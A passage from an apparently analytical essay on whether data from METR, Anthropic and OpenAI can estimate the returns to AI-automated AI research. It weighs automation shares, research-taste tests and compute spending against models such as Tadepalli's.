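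A METR experiment suggests that the extra feedback is still weak. The researchers compared spending on people with spending on AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. They estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. Agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This is evidence that extra work by the same agents soon stops helping. However, the agent results came from one run on one problem, so they can't show how much a more capable agent would add.

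### What companies' own figures can show about r

AI companies report rapid increases in automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

These shares don't measure research speed. If AI did 26% of the work without taking up any of people's time, and people spread their time evenly over the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%, or smaller if checking AI's work took up much of their time. The amount of code produced is an even less direct measure, since a company can produce far more code without producing better research ideas.

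The second share allows a rough test of Tadepalli's model. Work outside the automated share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a continuous rate of decline of about 0.7 a year. Replacing Tadepalli's estimate from task lengths with this rate, and keeping his other inputs, lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1. This suggests his capability condition may be less securely met than his estimate implies, but the comparison is crude. A company may not yet use AI for everything AI can do, and a share that starts near zero may rise slowly at first and much faster later. Anthropic also published only totals, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining work is harder to automate.

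Other internal data suggest slower progress. As described earlier, Naam reads them as showing that models handle much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmarks imply. If so, benchmark trends overstate how quickly AI is taking over research. But Naam's comparison covers only task length, and modellers would also need data on research effort to infer anything about r.

Evidence about judgement is just as hard to convert into an estimate of m. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The result supports the AI Futures Model's assumption that taste improves along with other abilities. It doesn't measure m, because a slightly better decision and a far better one each count as one win. To estimate m, a company would need to record how much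 more progress the better decisions produced with the same experiments.

A faster overall pace isn't enough either. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, is evidence of a substantial increase in research effort, but that can double the pace for a while even if r is well below 1. Anthropic's staff and chips also weren't fixed during that period, so the estimate doesn't show what software could have done alone.

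OpenAI's figures show why recent data are hard to use. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used to run these models also grew 100-fold in those six months and made up 5% of research spending, while staff and experiment compute kept growing threefold a year. Research effort would then have grown at a continuous rate of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. If efficiency still improved threefold a year, the simple ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.7. But that ratio is reliable only when growth is steady. After such a sudden increase in one input, some of the new effort might not yet have produced results.

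To estimate r from this period, researchers would need to know how efficiently companies train and run models at several fixed scales, and how that efficiency changed as research effort grew. They would also need to know how much companies spent on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending.
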